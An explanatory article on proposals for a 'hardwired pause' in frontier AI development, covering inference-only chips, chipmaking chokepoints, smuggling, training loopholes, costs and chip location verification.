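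Several of his proposals are of that kind. Governments could record where AI chips are and require that new ones work only if they securely report their location. They could encourage small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips, and keep chipmaking machines out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. Barnett also wants them to pay for research into how to distinguish training from inference, so that a future halt would not require switching off the AI systems people already use.

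## Chips that can run models but not train them

MIRI's draft treaty would leave today's chips in service and have inspectors check that nobody trains large models on them. Another proposal, published by 26 researchers in early October 2026, would replace the chips. Their working paper describes a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train models and make inference-only chips instead. These would run existing models quickly but be impractical for training new ones. Governments would register and monitor the chips already in service, then retire them as replacements arrived.

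The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the paper, explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus. They envision a stop of about ten years by both the United States and China. Neither country would have to trust the other, but each would need a way to confirm that the other had stopped. Krueger, another co-author, stresses that the new chips would run only approved models, so a thief or smuggler could not use them to develop more advanced AI.

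In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen add that some training-capable chips could remain in "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites for declared research. Krueger had earlier gone further and argued for dismantling AI hardware. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute*, he warns that it will become increasingly hard to rule out that somebody is using whatever chips remain to build a dangerous system.

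### What training needs from a chip

To run a model, a chip performs a forward pass, in which it multiplies numbers representing the text by the weights of the first layer, then passes the results through the remaining layers in order. Training adds a backward pass, which starts from the error in the prediction and works back through the layers to find how each weight should change.

A model with a single weight of 2 produces 6 when given an input of 3. If the right answer is 9, training should raise the weight. The chip needs to have stored the 3, because the input determines how much a change in the weight would affect the output. A real model produces billions of such intermediate results, which a chip can discard during inference as soon as the next layer has used them.

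Training also requires more precise numbers. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, which is often enough for running a model. But if neighbouring values are 0.1 apart and each training step should change a weight by 0.001, the chip rounds the weight back to its old value every time and the model learns nothing.

Finally, all the chips used in training share their results at every step, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* notes, so training needs fast links across the whole cluster. In inference, only the chips that hold the same copy of a model need to exchange data.

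| Feature | Training | Inference | Could a design leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward pass | About four operations per weight for each text fragment, on top of two for the forward pass | Not needed | Hard on a programmable chip, because it consists of the same kind of multiplication |
| Changeable weights | At every step | Only to load another model | Yes, by building the weights into the chip |
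| Memory | About 16 bytes per weight, plus intermediate results | Half a byte to 2 bytes per weight, plus a record of the conversation | Partly, since a developer could divide the model among more chips |
| Precision | Usually 16 bits or more for the stored weights | Often 4 to 8 bits | Partly, since DeepSeek did most of V3's training arithmetic in 8 bits |
| Fast links | Across the whole cluster | Among the chips that share one copy | Partly, since distributed training needs less traffic |

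Slowing a chip's arithmetic to hinder training would also slow part of inference. *Tools For The Job*, a newsletter article on AI hardware, divides inference into two phases. In the first, the chip reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units fully busy, much as training does. In the second, it writes the answer one fragment at a time and spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. A chip with little arithmetic power would therefore be slow at reading long documents or large amounts of code.

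Slowing the links is also less promising than it looks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that nobody yet makes chips with built-in networking limits, and that nobody has calculated which limit would prevent frontier training while still allowing other heavy computing.

That leaves two stronger designs. One fixes the weights of an approved model in the silicon, so they cannot be retrained. The other keeps the chip programmable but has it check a digital signature before it loads a model. The programmable version is more useful, because owners could switch to another approved model. It is also easier to defeat, since anyone who stole the signing key or disabled the check could use the chip as an ordinary AI chip.

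### Inference chips that already exist

Google built its first in-house AI chip, the TPU, only for inference. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) says that Google announced it in May 2016 and was using a successor that could train models a year later. A company with access to an advanced factory can evidently move quickly from inference-only chips to ones that can train. A chip described as an inference chip may also be able to train models. The same paper describes Trillium, a later TPU, as focused on inference, but Google used it to train Gemini 2.0.

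Most inference hardware now on the market has the same weakness. Nvidia bought the inference unit of the chip company Groq for $20 billion in December 2025, and in March 2026 it presented a system that combines Groq's chips with its own GPUs. AMD announced a similar partnership with Cerebras in July. In both systems, GPUs process the prompt and the specialised chips generate the answer, so every installation still contains GPUs that could train a model. Cerebras's chips can also train models.

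The closest thing to a true inference-only chip is the HC1, from the Toronto start-up Taalas. According to *Hardwired*, another newsletter article, it has the weights of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model permanently etched into it. Taalas claims the chip generates about 17,000 text fragments a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, and draws about 200 watts. Nobody had independently tested these figures when the article appeared.

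Taalas can put a different model on its HC1 chip by changing only two of about 100 metal layers, which takes roughly two months, according to *AI baked into silicon*. But the HC1 holds just 8 billion weights and is already near the largest size that factories can make. At the same density, DeepSeek's V4, with 1.6 trillion weights, would need 200 of these chips. Taalas has not yet shown that it can join that many into one fast system.

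The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* reported that Google expects the chip to run its models much more efficiently. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the chip company Cambricon proposed their own version in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), mainly to save energy. So far such chips have been a poor investment because the frontier model built into one may be out of date within months. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday point out that a pause would remove that problem.

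### Why chip factories are a point of control

The plan works only if governments can decide what kind of chips the factories make. *How to Catch a GPU* considers this feasible because there are so few suppliers. TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip, and it buys the mirrors for them from one German company, Zeiss.

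These machines are hard to move in secret because shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *AI Breakout Time*, a forum post that also proposes using ASML as the point of control, adds that governments can trace a $400 million sale far more easily than a $40,000 one.

Chipmaking has many other dependencies. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD finding that chip production can involve more than 1,000 steps and up to 500 specialised chemicals. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, are major suppliers of silicon wafers, and Japanese firms also provide many of the light-sensitive coatings. A country making everything itself would have to replace all of this, and *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

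Even factories that inspectors know about can make chips for prohibited customers. IFP's *The H20 Problem* says that TSMC made more than three million advanced processor dies for Chinese AI efforts, sometimes in violation of American rules. Inspectors would therefore need to check designs and customers as well as count machines. Checking designs would be harder for programmable inference chips than for hardwired ones, because a small change to the design might restore the ability to train.

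### How long China would need to replace the suppliers

China has come closest to building its own supply chain. Fithian says China can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs some foreign components. Its factories' output is also small. The Institute for Security and Technology cites an estimate that American rules would have let Chinese buyers import just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips China was expected to make in 2026.

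In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate the ultraviolet light but had not yet produced working chips. The Chinese government aimed for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercially available chips, though China has the advantage of knowing that the method works. Even a date in the mid-2030s would fall within a ten-year pause that began now.

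A country also does not need EUV machines to train a strong model. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 with an older kind of lithography, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 A100s. China's SMIC already makes Huawei's AI chips without EUV. A ban that covered only the newest machines would still let chipmakers produce chips like these.

The hardwired pause avoids part of the problem by assuming that China agrees to it. Fithian thinks other countries could greatly slow a superpower that openly refused, but would find it much harder to stop it. Holliday suggests the United States could pause alone for a while, which might make China interested in joining.

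### Finding and retiring the old chips

Even without any new supply, most of today's chips would keep working for several years. Krueger says governments could find and control more than 99.9% of them. Fithian says they could be found because chips are expensive business equipment, so companies keep purchase records and report them to the tax authorities to claim deductions.

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 0.1% would be about 20,000. Smuggling alone may exceed that. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips, cites a report that about $1 billion worth of Nvidia GPUs reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips. In October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server company accused of sending more than $300 million of equipment to China with false papers.

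Smugglers avoid the records that Fithian relies on. But most smuggled chips went to China, and a Chinese government that wanted the pause to succeed would have its own ways of finding them. The 99.9% figure is therefore more believable if both governments search seriously than if one wants to keep some chips in reserve.

Fithian also answers that a cheat would need far more than a few stray chips. He estimates that OpenAI used over 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. If these were Blackwell chips, each equal to about 2.25 H100s, the run took roughly 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP at the utilisation assumed earlier. A hidden group of 20,000 H100s would need almost five years to repeat it, and longer to train a better model.

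He adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. This agrees with Epoch's count by owner, but the higher estimates of China's share imply that China has 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million.

Factories would also need time to make enough inference-only chips to replace the old ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace what people already use. Until then, governments would have to rely on the same monitoring that a treaty on training runs would need, so in the early years the hardwired pause would be no easier to enforce than MIRI's treaty. Fithian acknowledges that the tools for this monitoring are still in development.

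### Reinforcement learning as a loophole

Reinforcement learning requires a model to make many attempts at a problem, and generating those attempts is inference. IFP points out that inference has become central to training for this reason, so an inference-only chip might do much of the computation for training.

Inference's share of the operations depends on how many of the model's attempts the developer trains on. A chip performs about two operations per weight to generate a fragment of text and six to train on it. If the developer trains on every attempt, inference accounts for a quarter of the operations. If the developer trains on one in eight, it accounts for 73%. Inference takes a larger share of the time, because chips spend much of text generation waiting for data from memory. If chips reach 10% of their top speed when generating text and 40% when training, inference takes 57% of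 the chip time when the developer trains on every attempt and 91% when the developer trains on one in eight.

Someone who gave that work to legal chips would need perhaps between a half and an eleventh as many hidden chips. They would have to load the changed model onto the legal chips after each round of training, which would not work on chips that run only signed models or on most hardwired chips. The HC1 is hardwired but has some ordinary memory for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model's behaviour. Developers often use adapters for post-training, and a trainer could keep the main model fixed and improve only the adapter.

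Removing the adapter memory would close this gap but make the models harder to correct. ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea* criticises hardwired models because their owners cannot correct or replace them without new chips. If users discovered that an approved model helped people make weapons, an adapter might fix the fault within days, whereas new chips would take months. Allowing only signed adapters seems a reasonable compromise, although someone would have to decide quickly which ones to approve.

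Holliday argues that the chips would stop recursive self-improvement because no model could use them to train a successor, but training is only one part of that process. A model running on legal chips could still design better training methods for use on hidden chips or after the pause. Faster chips and longer inference would both help it. If Taalas's claim holds for larger models, a hardwired chip could generate in about 49 seconds the text that takes an H200 an hour.

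### Training on many weaker chips

Anyone who could change the weights on an inference chip might be able to train a model without a backward pass. They could nudge all the weights at random, run the model before and after, and keep the change if the answers improved. Researchers at Princeton University used a refined version of this method in 2023 to adapt models with up to 66 billion weights. Each trial gives very little information, so the method is far too slow to train a frontier model from scratch, but it could still make useful adjustments to an existing one.

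Gaming hardware may be a bigger gap. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card is about a sixth as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic used in training, and the smuggled equipment in the Californian case allegedly included such cards. Matching 100,000 Blackwell chips would take about 1.35 million RTX 4090s, even if slow home connections and small memories did not slow the work. Those limits make such a training run impractical now, but a ban confined to data-centre chips would let manufacturers keep selling faster gaming cards. Governments would have to restrict these cards too or keep watching for projects that combine them.

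A reader of *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a forum post with a similar proposal, raised the same worry about hidden distributed training. The reply was that governments could verify a ban on hardware but not limits on software or compute. That is a fair reason to start with production, though restricting production does nothing about cards that people already own.

### Ten years of better methods

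Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say that a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. They also accept that better algorithms would make cheating easier to hide. The table shows how long 20,000 hidden H100s would need to match Astra if the compute required kept falling. It uses three rates of decline, the two low ones implied by experiments at a constant scale and the older standard estimate of threefold a year.

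| Yearly fall in compute needed | At the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 4.8 years | 15 months | 4 months |
| 1.57-fold | 4.8 years | 6 months | 19 days |
| 3-fold | 4.8 years | 7 days | 42 minutes |

If methods improve threefold a year, even 16 H100s could match Astra in about five weeks by the end of the decade. A ten-year pause is therefore plausible only if methods improve much more slowly than they have so far. Matching Astra would not by itself advance the frontier, but anyone who could do it in a week could use the same chips for a much larger training run.

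The plan would make training-capable chips scarce, which would slow the search for better methods because researchers need those chips to test their ideas. The scientific preserves would work against this slowdown unless governments limited what people could study or publish there. Most of the original hidden chips would also have failed by the tenth year. The lower rates are therefore the better guide, but even at those rates a secret project would have a realistic chance of success in the second half of the decade.

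The hardwired pause has one advantage over a cap on training runs. In Gan's model, growth in computing power steadily weakens a pause. If every new chip were unable to train models, that growth would no longer help anyone cheat.

### What it would cost, and who would object

The chips that Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2026 are worth roughly $345 billion, at about $15,000 per H100-equivalent. Nvidia would not lose all of that revenue, since the same factories could make inference-only chips. But it would lose much of its advantage, which Stratechery attributes largely to its command of high-bandwidth memory and networking. A chip like the HC1 uses neither high-bandwidth memory nor Nvidia's software. The three memory makers could lose even more, while companies such as Taalas would gain.

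AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that AI developers could keep earning money by using their current chips to serve customers. If governments retired chips only at the end of their normal life, the owners would lose little. Retiring them earlier would be expensive but would shorten the period in which old chips remained a danger.

Customers would be limited to the same few models for years. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday warn that the companies behind approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevented it. They also doubt whether American and Chinese leaders would have the patience to cooperate for so long. But they argue that each side would know that if it cheated, the agreement could end and its later losses could exceed its early gains.

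Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part. In October 2026, Ted Lieu and Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, both said slowing AI development was not an option, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Guthrie's reason was that China would not stop. Holliday replies that politicians' views could change quickly if AI-enabled attacks disabled critical infrastructure.

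### Chips that report their location

A milder measure would let chips train models but require them to report their location. In one version, a trusted server sends the chip a question and times its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. If the server is in Singapore, a chip in Shenzhen could not pass for a local one, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy.

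*5G CATS* proposes using the 5G mobile network to authorise chips according to their location. According to the paper, investigators in recent smuggling cases had to reconstruct the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later. A chip that needed regular authorisation to keep working would also lose its value to smugglers.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that could be ready in about a year. These cover where the chips are, who is using them and for what, because a banned customer may still be using chips in an approved Malaysian data centre. Avellar and Grunewald think such checks could later support international agreements on AI. For a hardwired pause, location reports would make it easier to register the old chips and notice when any disappeared, but would not stop the owner of a known data centre from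 training a model there.

Chinese officials already distrust such features. In July 2025, after American politicians had called for chip tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contained secret controls. That December it said it had built software that customers could use to check where their chips were, but the software is optional, so a smuggler would have no reason to switch it on.

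The main American bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced in May 2025. Members of both parties introduced a version in the House the same month. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on export-controlled chips. It would also require exporters to report any diverted chips. According to *5G CATS*, American controls in November 2026 still governed only sales and did not verify where chips ended up. Any version of the bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.
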